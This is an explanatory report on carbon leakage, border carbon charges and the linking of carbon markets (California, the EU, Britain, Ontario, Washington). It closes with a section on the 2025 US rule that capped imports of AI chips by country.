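California imports about a third of its electricity, and a cap on only its own plants would not have covered the emissions from that power. When its market opened in January 2013, the state therefore required importers to hand over allowances for those emissions. This is a border adjustment, and its weakness is that the charge depends on where importers say the power comes from.

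Suppose a utility in a neighbouring state owns a dam and a coal plant that each produce 1,000 megawatt-hours, and sells the coal power to California and the hydropower at home. The coal plant emits 1 ton per megawatt-hour, so at an allowance price of $20 per ton, the importer owes $20,000. If the utility instead sells the hydropower to California and the coal power at home, the importer owes nothing. California's recorded emissions fall by 1,000 tons, although both plants run as before and only the contracts have changed. Economists call this resource shuffling.

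A coal plant's owner can benefit even without a dam. If an importer cannot or does not name the source of its power, California applies a default emission rate of 0.428 metric tons per megawatt-hour, roughly that of a gas plant. The importer in the example would then owe $8,560 instead of $20,000. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) calls this "laundering". About 26% of California's electricity imports had no specified source between 2013 and 2016.

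The emissions that importers had to cover fell from 36.2 million metric tons in 2013 to 21 million in 2016. Some of this fall was surely real, because cheap gas was displacing coal across the West. To see how much the market itself might have changed, Lo Prete and colleagues simulated the western grid with and without California's carbon price:

| Simulated effect of California's market, in million metric tons | 2013 | 2016 |
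|---|---|---|
| Emissions of California's own plants | −1.1 | −6.6 |
| Emissions recorded for imported power | −11.8 | −13.9 |
| Total change on California's books | −12.9 | −20.5 |
| Actual change across the western grid | about −0.7 | about +2 |
| Leakage rate | 94% | 110% |

The leakage rate here is the share of the recorded cut in emissions that did not lower emissions across the grid. Most of the recorded cut came from imports, where relabelling is easiest. The simulation assumes that companies can rearrange their contracts at no cost and foresee prices perfectly, so it is a better guide to how much leakage the rules allowed than to how much occurred.

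Lo Prete and colleagues also estimated leakage from how plants ran in practice. They matched western plants with plants in the eastern and Texan grids that had run at similar levels at the same times of day in 2009 and 2010. After the market opened, California's gas plants ran about 9% less during the day, compared with their matches, and coal plants elsewhere in the West ran more, mostly in the evening. This timing doesn't fit leakage well, since the grid could store very little power in those years and coal burned in the evening can't have replaced gas at noon. California's boom in solar power probably explains part of the daytime fall.

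The resulting estimates of leakage range from 41% to 218% in 2013 and from 17% to 177% in 2016. Even the low ends of these ranges are somewhat doubtful. The calculation includes only the seasons and times of day when California's plants ran less and plants in at least one outside region ran more, which makes a finding of no leakage unlikely. It also takes the change in import emissions from the simulation, so the two results are not fully independent. The evidence is consistent with a lot of relabelling, but nobody has measured the amount precisely.

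California could make it harder for importers to claim the default rate, as Lo Prete and colleagues suggest. They also cite work by Xu and Hobbs on a charge that ignores the named source and applies one rate to all imports, based on the plants that would run more if California bought more. The utility with the dam and the coal plant would then gain nothing by swapping its contracts. But power from a wind farm outside the state would face the same charge as power from a coal plant, so California would no longer reward importers for choosing wind.

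### Factories inside and outside the cap

Electricity is unusually easy to move. *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) examines whether California's market also led industrial companies to move production. According to Fisher College of Business's *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*, the study's data cover 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015, excluding utilities.

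Companies that had trouble raising money moved output and emissions from California to other states, but only where they already owned similar plants with spare capacity. Companies with easy access to finance did not do this, and did not reduce their total emissions either. This resembles the shifts within Chinese corporate groups, except that in California the shift depended on a company's finances. A company short of cash may be unable to pay for cleaner equipment, so using an idle plant in Nevada or Texas is its cheapest way to comply.

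European studies covering the same period found much less movement. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported for each region of the world between 2007 and 2014. The EU's carbon market regulated 261 of them. If these companies had moved production to escape it, their emissions would have fallen in Europe and risen elsewhere, relative to the other companies' emissions. The study found no sign of this, even among energy-intensive companies or in countries with lax climate policies. Multinationals should be the quickest to move, because they already have plants abroad. Stump also cites work by Jonathan Colmer and colleagues, who found that firms in the EU market cut emissions significantly by investing in cleaner technology, and who found little evidence of leakage.

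Europe's results might be due to free allowances, low prices or the high cost of moving. A simple condition shows how the three fit together. As in the Chinese market, making one unit less at home saves a firm p × (e − b), the allowance price times the gap between the unit's emissions and the free allowances that go with it. If m is the extra cost of making the unit abroad and bringing it back, the firm gains by moving if

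p × (e − b) > m.

Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the steelmaker receives 1.8 free allowances for it, and an allowance costs €8. Moving production out of Europe saves 0.2 × €8, or €1.60 a tonne, which would not cover the cost of shipping the steel back. If the price rises to €80 and the free allowances end, moving saves €160. A coal plant in a RGGI state that needs one $5 allowance per megawatt-hour, and receives none free, saves $5 for each megawatt-hour it stops generating. If a gas plant across the border can supply that power for only $3 more, production moves there even though the carbon price is lower than in Europe.

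| | Free allowances | How production moves | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants in RGGI | Few | Another plant on the same grid runs more | About half of the cut leaked |
| Power sold to California | Importers must cover emissions | Sellers rewrite contracts or use the default rate | Leakage probable, amount very uncertain |
| Industry in California | Most | Companies use idle plants in other states | Only financially constrained companies moved |
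| Multinationals in the EU | Most | Companies use plants on other continents | No movement detected |

Free allowances keep a firm from moving production only if it would lose them by leaving. Under EU rules, a plant that closed generally stopped receiving them. But free allowances did not prevent leakage in every case. California also gave industrial plants most of their allowances free, in proportion to output, and some companies still moved.

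Low prices alone can't explain the difference either. EU allowances cost less than €10 for most of 2012 to 2014, but RGGI's were cheaper still. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reasonably conclude that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage among multinationals, but the RGGI evidence suggests their conclusion doesn't extend to electricity. A low price also makes leakage harder to detect, because a small cut in emissions causes only a small increase elsewhere, even if the leakage rate is high.

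The cost of moving best explains why power leaked and steel did not, but it can't be separated cleanly from the other two explanations because no study has compared similar industries that differed in only one of the three. The European findings also come from 2007 to 2014, when p was low and b was high. Since 2021 the EU price has mostly been above €50, and more recent evidence shows that when European multinationals face higher carbon prices at home, emissions at their African subsidiaries rise. It would be unwise to rely on the earlier findings once free allowances have gone.

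### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Since 1 January 2026, importers have owed certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU's allowance price. An importer can deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. The deduction would be very small for steel from a Chinese mill close to its benchmark, because the mill receives nearly all its allowances free. The EU also exempts countries that have linked their carbon markets to its own, which is one reason Britain has sought a link.

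The charge grows as free allowances shrink. In 2026 European producers lose 2.5% of their free allowances, and by 2034 they will have lost them all. To treat importers and European producers equally, the EU reduces an importer's bill by the free allowances that a European producer would have received. In the steel example, the 1.8 free allowances fall to 1.755 in 2026. At €80, a producer or importer whose steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions pays for 0.245 tonnes, or about €20. In 2034 each would pay for the full 2 tonnes, or €160. A European steelmaker therefore would not avoid the charge by moving abroad and selling back into Europe.

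The border charge does not protect exports. A European mill that sells steel in Egypt will eventually pay the full €160, receive no refund at the border, and compete with mills that pay nothing. Its Egyptian customers may switch to a dirtier supplier. The charge also does not prevent leakage through fuel prices, because coal becomes cheaper for everyone else when Europe burns less of it.

The charge also misses steel that arrives inside finished goods. If a foreign manufacturer makes a washing machine from steel that carried no carbon charge and sells it in Europe, the importer owes nothing for the steel. European appliance makers then pay more for their materials than their foreign rivals do, so leakage moves down the supply chain. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, and creating a temporary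 fund to help producers that risk losing sales abroad. Each extension brings in goods with more parts and more suppliers, whose emissions are harder to verify.

Relabelling works for steel much as it does for electricity. A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest at home or in Asia. Its European customers pay a low charge, and total emissions stay the same. The EU has at least avoided California's mistake with the default rate. An importer without verified data must generally use the exporting country's average plus a mark-up, so importers gain less by hiding the source of unusually dirty steel. But a producer can still send Europe steel from its cleanest mill and report the emissions truthfully.

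The first year can provide little evidence on whether the charge prevents leakage. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 goods until February 2027, and have until the end of September 2027 to hand them over. The amounts are also small, as the €20 in the example shows, and importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year owe nothing. Companies may already be changing suppliers because they expect the full charge, but relabelling would also appear as a change of supplier. Distinguishing the two will require data on what foreign mills produce for all their customers, which European customs records do not contain.

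## Britain and Ontario: leaving a shared market

Governments have rarely split a working carbon market. Britain traded allowances with the rest of the European Union for sixteen years, left the shared market at the end of 2020, and agreed in November 2026 to link with it again. Ontario joined California and Quebec's market in January 2018 and left within six months. The two exits are nearly before-and-after tests of what dividing a market costs, but in both cases other things changed at the same time.

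### Six years apart

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 with Britain in it, and Britain started its own in 2021. Both cover power stations, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026) puts coverage at around 40% of emissions in the EU and 25% in Britain. Power stations in Northern Ireland stayed in the EU market because they share a wholesale electricity market with the Republic of Ireland.

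The separation went smoothly for firms. Britain left at the end of a compliance year, so its firms settled their 2020 emissions with EU allowances, and any allowances they had saved stayed valid in the EU. They needed British allowances for emissions from January 2021 onward.

Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) reports that British allowances have been cheaper than EU ones since the scheme began. For long stretches of 2021 and 2022, however, they cost more. In December 2021 the price was high enough to trigger a mechanism that lets ministers release extra allowances, although they decided not to. The lasting discount dates from 2023. Figures from ICAP, from Brannvoll (2026), in *CBAM enters into force*, and from two Bloomberg reports, Rigzone's *UK, EU Agree to Link Carbon Markets in Post-Brexit Reset* and Mint's *EU Close to Deal to Link UK Carbon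 Market After Brexit Split*, show how it developed:

| Date | EU price per tonne | British price per tonne | British discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, average | about €84 | £55.54 | about €20 |
| 2024, average | about €65 | about £37 | about €20 |
| Early 2025, at its widest | | | over €40 |
| 19 May 2025, when both sides promised a link | €70.06 | up to £52.40 | under €10 |
| Early January 2026 | €88.00 | £67.25 | €10.40 |
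| First half of 2026, average | | | 21.8% |
| Early November 2026 | €86.55 | £64.81 | roughly €10 |
| 20 November 2026, when they agreed one | about €82 | about £60 | roughly €10 |

The discount on British allowances fell from over €40 to under €10 within a few months of 2025, even though no firm could use them in the EU at any point in the period the table covers.

### What the price gap measures

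The price gap lasted because firms could not trade across the closed border, but the border did not cause it. After 2020 the biggest difference between the two markets was probably in their caps. Rigzone attributes the divergence to stricter rules the EU adopted to cut its emissions by 55% by 2030. Britain also lowered its cap, to 92.1 million tonnes in 2024, but softened the change by releasing 53.5 million extra allowances between 2024 and 2027.

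Britain's auctions also had a minimum price. The UK ETS Authority, through which the United Kingdom's four governments run the market, raised it from £22 to £28 for 2026 to account for inflation. Since the market price has stayed well above both figures, the minimum can't explain much of the gap.

A separate tax probably explains more. British fossil-fuel generators pay £18 a tonne on top of the allowance price. With allowances at £60, they pay £78, or roughly €90, which is more than EU generators pay. Because of the tax, they burn less gas and need fewer allowances, which lowers the allowance price for everyone else. British steelworks have therefore faced a lower carbon price than their EU competitors, while British power stations have faced a higher one. The allowance price alone doesn't show the higher price for power stations.

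Expectations affect the price because firms can save allowances. A trader who thinks the markets will link can buy a British allowance now, keep it, and sell it at the common price later. Ignoring interest and any payment for risk, and writing π for the probability that traders give to a link,

British price today = π × (expected price with a link) + (1 − π) × (expected price without one).

Suppose traders expect a permit to sell for €80 if the markets are linked and €45 if they are not. If they think a link is impossible, the price is €45. If they think it has a 50% chance, the price is €62.50, and at 90% it is €76.50. The gap between the current price and €80 narrows from €35 to €3.50, although neither government has changed its cap or allowed permits to be traded across the border.

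Daily prices fit this account. British allowances rose by as much as 8.4% on the day in May 2025 when Britain and the EU promised a link. On 18 December 2025 the two sides said they would finish negotiating before their next summit, and the price rose 5% to £63 while the gap narrowed by 11.5%, according to S&P Global's *UK carbon prices rally 5% on pledge to finalize linking negotiations* (2025). The gap barely moved in November 2025 when EU governments approved their negotiating mandate (S&P Global, *EU Council greenlights UK carbon market linkage negotiations*, 2025), presumably because traders had expected the approval.

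So the €10 gap of November 2026 is a poor measure of what separation costs. The €40 gap of early 2025 may be closer, though some traders were surely betting on a link even then. The gap also might not have lasted. The British minister Blair McDougall writes in *Pollution has a price* that, without a link, British prices were forecast to rise above EU levels later this decade. If that is right, Britain would have gone from the cheap side (A in the earlier example) to the expensive side (B).

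### The terms of the link

Britain and the EU promised to link their emissions trading systems in May 2025, and negotiations began in early 2026, according to Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency. The negotiations finished at a summit on 20 November 2026. *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026), the British government's explanation of the main obligations, appeared the same day, before the legal text. The numerical limits below come from a Bloomberg report in Mint that relied on unnamed people who knew the draft, so the final text could differ.

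If the two sides keep to their timetable, a firm in either market will be able to use allowances from both starting on 1 January 2028. Firms will also be able to use either kind to cover their 2027 emissions, which they must do by 30 September 2028. Trade should remove any lasting price gap, because firms would buy a British allowance at €72 rather than an equivalent EU one at €82. The two systems will remain legally separate, and each side will keep issuing its own allowances.

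Britain could still issue more allowances, and a small partner has an unusually strong reason to. In a market about fifteen times the size of Britain's, one more British allowance would sell for about €80 and barely lower the price. The draft therefore limits Britain's supply. The EU accepts Britain's existing caps for 2028 to 2030, and from 2031 Britain may issue at most 7.1% of the number of allowances the EU issues.

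This is close to the remedy the Kyoto system lacked, because the seller no longer controls its next cap. It also gives the EU a good deal of influence over British climate policy. If the EU cuts its supply by a tenth, Britain's maximum also falls by a tenth. Britain can always issue less than the maximum, but in a linked market that would mostly raise its own costs, since the price would hardly change.

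Britain must also create a supply reserve. The EU has one, which takes in allowances when firms have saved up too many and releases them when firms run short. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports that the EU surplus was 1,023 million allowances in 2025. That exceeded a threshold of 833 million by 190 million, so the EU will withhold 190 million allowances from its auctions over the following year. Without a British reserve, the EU would withhold allowances to support the price while Britain sold all of its own at that price. The UK ETS Authority had decided against such a reserve for a standalone market.

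The British reserve will start with at least 29.5 million allowances. Before 2030, Britain and the EU will decide on any adjustment needed to bring it to at least 6.7% of what the EU's reserve holds in 2029. The EU cancels allowances in its reserve above 400 million, but *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (Kefeli, 2026) reports a provisional deal to raise that threshold to 700 million. If the EU's reserve is at the threshold in 2029, Britain would need about 27 million allowances under the old threshold, which the starting 29.5 million would cover, or about 47 million under the new one, which is about 17 million more than the starting amount.

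Britain's auction floor will end when the link begins. If the common price fell to £20 while Britain refused to sell below £28, British firms would buy from the EU, the British auctions would sell nothing, and the treasury would lose the revenue. The unsold allowances would support the price a little, mostly benefiting governments and allowance holders in the EU. Ending the floor avoids this, but it also removes Britain's guarantee to investors that carbon will not become very cheap. From then on, only the two reserves and the caps will protect against a glut.

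The agreement also requires "dynamic alignment", which means that Britain must write future EU rules on emissions trading into its own law. Without shared rules, one side could still give its firms an advantage at the same allowance price by measuring emissions loosely or giving its steelmakers more free allowances per tonne of steel. The European Commission calls Britain's part in new rules a "decision-shaping role", according to CAPA's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026). British officials can comment while the EU drafts a rule but have no vote on it. The Irish Times' *What’s in the EU-UK reset deal?* (2026) reports that the wider set of agreements almost collapsed over how much influence Britain would have on the EU laws it must apply.

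Each side will exempt the other's goods from its border charge. EU law allows this only if the two markets are fully linked and firms actually pay the carbon price, without preferential rebates. The exemption must therefore wait until the link is in place, and signing the agreement is not enough. British steel and cement will remain subject to the EU's charge through 2026 and 2027, and Britain's charge starts in January 2027, so goods will face a charge in both directions during 2027.

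The EU's border charge may already be diverting trade to Britain. The Construction Index's *UK and EU link emissions trading* reports that the Mineral Products Association, which represents British cement makers, saw in customs data an apparent surge in imports of possibly high-carbon cement and concrete after the charge took effect. The association has a commercial interest in this claim, and customs data record where cement came from but not how much carbon its makers emitted. Still, producers who face a new charge in the EU and none in Britain have an obvious reason to sell to Britain instead.

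### What could still delay it

Both sides must ratify the agreement, which in the EU requires approval by the European Parliament and the member states. Mint reports that the agreement's entry into force also depends on two other deals from the same summit, on food standards and visas for young people, although the parties could apply the link provisionally before then. The Irish Times reports that the link is also subject to a deal on university tuition fees. The EU must then add Britain to its list of exempt countries by a further legal act.

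Few of these conditions concern carbon. Economic models of linking treat negotiating costs as a sum of money that the partners can split, but here a dispute over student fees could hold up a carbon market. There is also opposition to carbon pricing itself. Kemi Badenoch, who leads the opposition Conservatives, wants to abolish the carbon levies. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, less than two years after the link is due to start.

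### Who pays when the British price rises

Suppose the British price is €72 and the EU price is €82, with the 71 million and 1,000 million allowances given earlier. If both sides can expand their cuts equally easily for their size, the common price is the average of the two prices weighted by allowances, about €81.30. The British price rises by €9.30 and the EU price falls by about 70 cents.

Each British allowance is then worth €9.30 more, or about €660 million across all 71 million. The EU's 1,000 million allowances lose the same total, or about €0.66 each, which hardly anyone would notice. In Britain the gain goes to the treasury for the allowances it auctions, to firms for those they receive free, and to anyone who saved allowances from earlier years. Much of this gain has already occurred. A trader who bought at the 2024 average of about £37 could have sold for £60 on the day of the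 agreement, so those who guessed early that the link would come may have gained the most from it.

British firms that have to buy allowances lose. The chemicals company Ineos warned on the day of the agreement that the link would increase costs for British businesses in the short term. A plant with free allowances for 80% of its emissions would pay the extra €9.30 on the other 20%, or about €1.90 for each tonne it emits, while one with no free allowances would pay the full amount. McDougall's claim that the deal lowers prices in the long term is compatible with Ineos's warning, because he compares them with a forecast for later years. But the government can't count on both of the benefits it advertised, lower prices and more revenue, in the same year. *Unpacking the UK-EU deal* (2025) reports that the government expected significant revenue from bringing its lower allowance price up towards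 the EU's. If the link instead lowers British prices, as McDougall predicts for later years, the treasury collects less per allowance.

Electricity customers might pay less. A gas-fired power station emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so an increase of €9.30 a tonne, or about £8, adds roughly £3 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. The government has signalled that it will end the £18-a-tonne tax in April 2028, which would take off about £7. When gas sets the price of power, the two changes together would lower it by around £4 per megawatt-hour. That saving would come from the tax cut, though, which the government could make without a link.

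Published estimates of the deal's overall benefit are much larger than any figure calculated above. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which negotiated the deal, expects it to add up to £3.8 billion a year to the British economy by 2040, a little over 0.1% of the economy's present size. Trade in allowances can account for only a small part of this. Even if all 71 million British allowances were traded across the border at a starting price gap of €10, the saving would average €5 each and total €355 million, less than a tenth of the department's figure. At a gap of €40, the maximum saving would be €1.4 billion, still well short. Most of the £3.8 billion must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably easier exports and the investment that follows from them.

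The department also says the deal could free exports worth £6.5 billion from the EU's border charge, though the charge itself would be far smaller. Energy UK, a trade association funded by energy companies, estimates the link could save British industry around £800 million a year. The government used the same figure in May 2025 for the border charges that exporters would avoid. But importers can deduct the carbon price a producer has already paid in Britain, so the charge depends on the gap between EU and British carbon prices. At a gap of €10 a tonne, a charge of £800 million would require exports with over 90 million tonnes of emissions, about as much as Britain's entire cap in 2024. The estimate must rest on a much wider gap, on British producers keeping free allowances that EU producers have lost, or on large costs beyond the charge itself.

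Vikram Balachandar of the consultancy Frontier Economics, quoted by Rigzone, expects a more consistent carbon price and "a much deeper market" to reduce costs for industry on both sides. He does not estimate the savings in the quoted remarks, but the benefit of a deeper market does not depend on a lasting price gap.

### Volatility and shared risk

Carbon prices move with the weather, the price of gas and the state of the economy. When two markets link, a shock in one spreads over both. Suppose two markets of equal size have prices with the same standard deviation, σ, which measures how far a price typically strays from its average. The linked price is the average of the two stand-alone prices, so if ρ is the correlation between them,

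standard deviation of the linked price = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

If the shocks are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation falls to σ/√2, a cut of 29%. If the same shocks hit both markets, ρ is 1 and linking does not reduce it, because the partner is short of allowances at the same time.

Because Britain's market is smaller than the EU's, the table adds a case in which Britain has 71 allowances for every 1,000 in the EU and its stand-alone price is twice as volatile. Doubled volatility is plausible in a small market, where closing a single steelworks noticeably affects demand, but it is only an assumption.

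| Correlation of shocks | Volatility in two equal markets | Volatility in Britain | Volatility in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −29% | −53% | −6% |
| 0.5 | −13% | −50% | +1% |
| 1 | 0% | −47% | +7% |

Britain gains a lot in every row because linking largely replaces its own price volatility with the EU's. A shock that would have raised Britain's stand-alone price by €10 raises the common price by about €0.70, while one that would have raised the EU's stand-alone price by €10 raises it by €9.30. If Britain's price were less volatile than the EU's before linking, linking could make it more volatile. Shocks in the two markets are probably quite strongly correlated, because both markets depend on European gas prices and are often affected by the same cold, still winters.

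Some price movements come from a lack of liquidity rather than from such shocks. In an illiquid market, a firm can't buy or sell many allowances without moving the price against itself. A generator that sells next year's electricity today will usually buy the allowances today too, to fix its profit, and in an illiquid market the dealer on the other side charges more for the risk of being stuck with them. *Unpacking the UK-EU deal* therefore predicts lower hedging costs for British industry even as the allowances themselves become more expensive. Liquidity can improve even if every shock is shared, so the zero in the table's last row somewhat understates the benefit.

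Sharing risk also saves money on the cuts themselves. The gain from a link grows with the square of the price gap, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Over many years, therefore,

average gain = [(average gap)² + variance of the gap] / (2(sA + sB)).

The first part comes from moving cuts to the place where they are usually cheaper, and the second from moving them to wherever they are cheaper that year. In the example of A and B, the gap is 80 in half the years and 40 in the rest, for an average of 60, so the first part is 450 and the second is 50.

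The gain was split much more evenly in the five power-sector markets that Doda, Quemin and Taschini studied, where shocks accounted for about half of it. That share falls below 40% if firms can save and borrow allowances between years. British and EU firms can save allowances but can't borrow freely from later years, so their share should lie somewhere in between. A study of the average price gap alone would miss the gain from shocks, which could be the larger part for similar neighbours like Britain and the EU.

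### Ontario's six months

Ontario started a carbon market in 2017 and linked it to those of California and Quebec on 1 January 2018. The three held two joint auctions, in February and May. In June, Ontario's voters elected Doug Ford, who had promised to scrap the market. He confirmed the plan on 15 June, before taking office, and that same day California and Quebec blocked transfers between their firms' accounts and Ontario's. On 3 July the new government revoked the market's rules and banned Ontario firms from trading allowances.

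Under the linking agreement, a party that wanted to leave was supposed to try to give twelve months' notice and to leave at the end of a compliance period. Ontario did neither. California and Quebec blocked transfers, which kept Ontario's firms from selling them a large number of allowances that had just become useless in Ontario.

California and Quebec continued to accept every allowance their own firms held, including those Ontario had issued, but allowances in Ontario accounts became worthless, even those California had issued. Ontario's auctions had raised almost C$3 billion, and the province set aside about C$5 million for compensation. It reasoned that firms had already used most of their allowances to cover their emissions since 2017. It paid nothing to fuel suppliers, which could have passed the cost on to customers, or to traders with no emissions of their own.

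One of those traders, a subsidiary of the American company Koch Industries, had spent about US$30 million at the May auction. It brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In March 2024 the tribunal dismissed the case, holding that the allowances were not an investment protected by the treaty. A firm that buys allowances in a linked market therefore relies on the politics of the place where it keeps them, and it may have no remedy if a new government cancels them.

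Ontario's exit also created a problem for California and Quebec, which had received about 13 million more allowances from Ontario than they had sent there. While Ontario had a cap, each of those allowances represented a tonne that an Ontario firm could no longer emit. Once the cap was gone, they became surplus allowances, or "hot air", and would have let firms in California and Quebec emit about 13 million extra tonnes with no matching cut in Ontario. The two governments later withdrew a similar number of their own allowances to compensate.

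Prices in the remaining market hardly changed when Ontario left. Allowances sold for $14.65 in the May auction and $15.05 in August, the first auction without Ontario. This is weak evidence about the cost of the new border, because both prices were just above the legal minimum and could not have fallen much. Ontario's firms still faced carbon pricing, since Canada's federal government imposed its own in the province from 2019.

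Britain's departure from the EU market hurt allowance holders far less than Ontario's departure from its own shared market, mainly because holders had advance notice and the clean break came at the end of a year. Britain's new agreement with the EU sets out how either side can end it. How much those terms protect firms will depend on whether saved allowances stay valid on both sides after a split.

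### Washington's plan to join California

Washington State opened its own market in 2023 and decided the same year to seek a link with California and Quebec. In March 2024 the three governments announced that they were working towards a link, and Washington's legislature changed the state's market rules to suit one. That November voters rejected a proposal to repeal the market, which removed the most immediate risk that Washington would abandon its market as Ontario had. As of November 2026 the link does not appear to be operating. Before California can join, its governor must formally find, among other things, that Washington's rules are at least as strict as California's and that the link would not weaken enforcement.

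Washington's position is the reverse of Britain's, because it is a small market with a high price. During 2025 its allowances sold for around $60, about twice as much as California's. If Washington makes up a seventh of the combined market, and prices are again weighted by market size, the common price would be about $34. Washington's emitters would pay about $26 less for each allowance, and California's about $4 more. Washington state would lose more than 40% of its auction revenue, which pays for clean transport and other climate programmes.

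## Ceilings on AI chips by country: the US diffusion rule of 2025

The United States has come closer than any other government to rationing computing power by country. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued a rule setting a numerical ceiling on the advanced AI chips most countries could import. American companies design most of these chips, and US export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the ceilings would have reached nearly everywhere. The next administration withdrew the rule before its main requirements came into force, so any account of its effects is a projection.

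The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, wrote the rule to protect national security. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the rule also aimed to leave fewer spare chips in places from which smugglers could move them to China. The rule did not cap the world's computing power, because chips that Malaysia could not import after reaching its ceiling could still go to Texas.

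### Allied, capped and embargoed countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could import chips without a ceiling, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse a licence for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country had a ceiling, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Yemen, and NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states.

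BIS measured the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little over 15,800. BIS (2025) allowed every capped country, including both India and Malta, the same basic total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. CSIS puts their price at roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would normally grant licences until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the US government security assurances could get up to twice as much.

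There were several ways to bring in chips without using any of this room:

| Route into a capped country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s | Uses up the country's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| National authorisation | 5,064 million TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 | No |
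| Universal authorisation | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one capped country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company | No |

Under the exception for small orders, ten buyers that each took the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027 would together have received more chips than the country's ceiling. None of them could have built a very large cluster, though, and BIS set the limit with that in mind. Its notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes the quantity as well below what training the most advanced models requires.

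A company could apply for a national authorisation to run data centres in one country. To qualify, it had to meet American security standards, avoid ties to the Chinese military and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain. An approved company could install more than six times that country's ceiling. The ceiling would therefore have mainly constrained large buyers that could not or would not meet these conditions.

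Only companies from the United States and the 18 allies could have got a universal authorisation, which covered many countries at once. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in any one capped country and 250,000 in all of them combined. An American company would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Like China's output-based carbon allowances, these limits rose as the company grew. A company with 7% of its chips in Malaysia could have added one more there by adding about 13 elsewhere.

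The rule also restricted AI training by country. Companies with either authorisation needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models (the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP) in a capped country, or to rent out chips for such training to a customer based in one. The default quota for frontier training runs in a capped country was therefore zero.

### Unused room that nobody could sell

Countries could not sell the unused part of their ceilings to each other. If Paraguay imported 1,000 chips, it could not transfer the other 48,900 to Malaysia. The ceiling was only a number that BIS consulted when an exporter applied for a licence, so Paraguay's government held no allowance to sell. The compute permits that researchers proposed in 2026, by contrast, would be tradable.

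The closest equivalent to trade under the rule was a company moving its own chips between countries. An American cloud company with a universal authorisation could do this if it gave BIS 60 days' notice and stayed within its shares. A company with a national authorisation had to apply again for each country. Large American firms could therefore have shifted chips to wherever they earned most, an option that a Malaysian firm did not have.

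### Objections and the defence

The objections from capped countries were partly about status. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent their exclusion because they had strongly supported American security policy. It also expected countries with money and ambitions in AI to object to being kept at least a generation behind. They might respond by building systems that depended less on American technology, or by turning to openly published models, many of them Chinese.

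CSIS projected that Malaysia would lose the most. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with Chinese companies among the main tenants.

American companies objected too. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that many in the technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm US firms. Nvidia and Oracle opposed it publicly. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS projected would put the company over the 7% limit.

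The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the rule by arguing that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were small enough to need no licence. Some capped countries in the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any purchase, so the exception for small orders would have loosened controls on them. Defenders also pointed out that the United States and its allies already had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity, about the share the rule required each company to keep there.

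That average offers limited reassurance because a limit on each company's share constrains companies that differ from the average, as Oracle did. A count of existing data centres also leaves out countries that had only begun to build.

CSIS also objected that the ceiling would allow fewer chips as they improved, from 49,900 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. Each of these totals provides the same computing power, so a capped country would have kept the same allowance but fallen further behind uncapped countries, where companies could buy as many of the new chips as they could power.

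### What replaced the ceilings

BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some security requirements. In May it told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The replacement took eighteen months, and until then exporters worked under older controls. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises these as requiring a licence for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and for chips going anywhere to a company based in China or another embargoed country.

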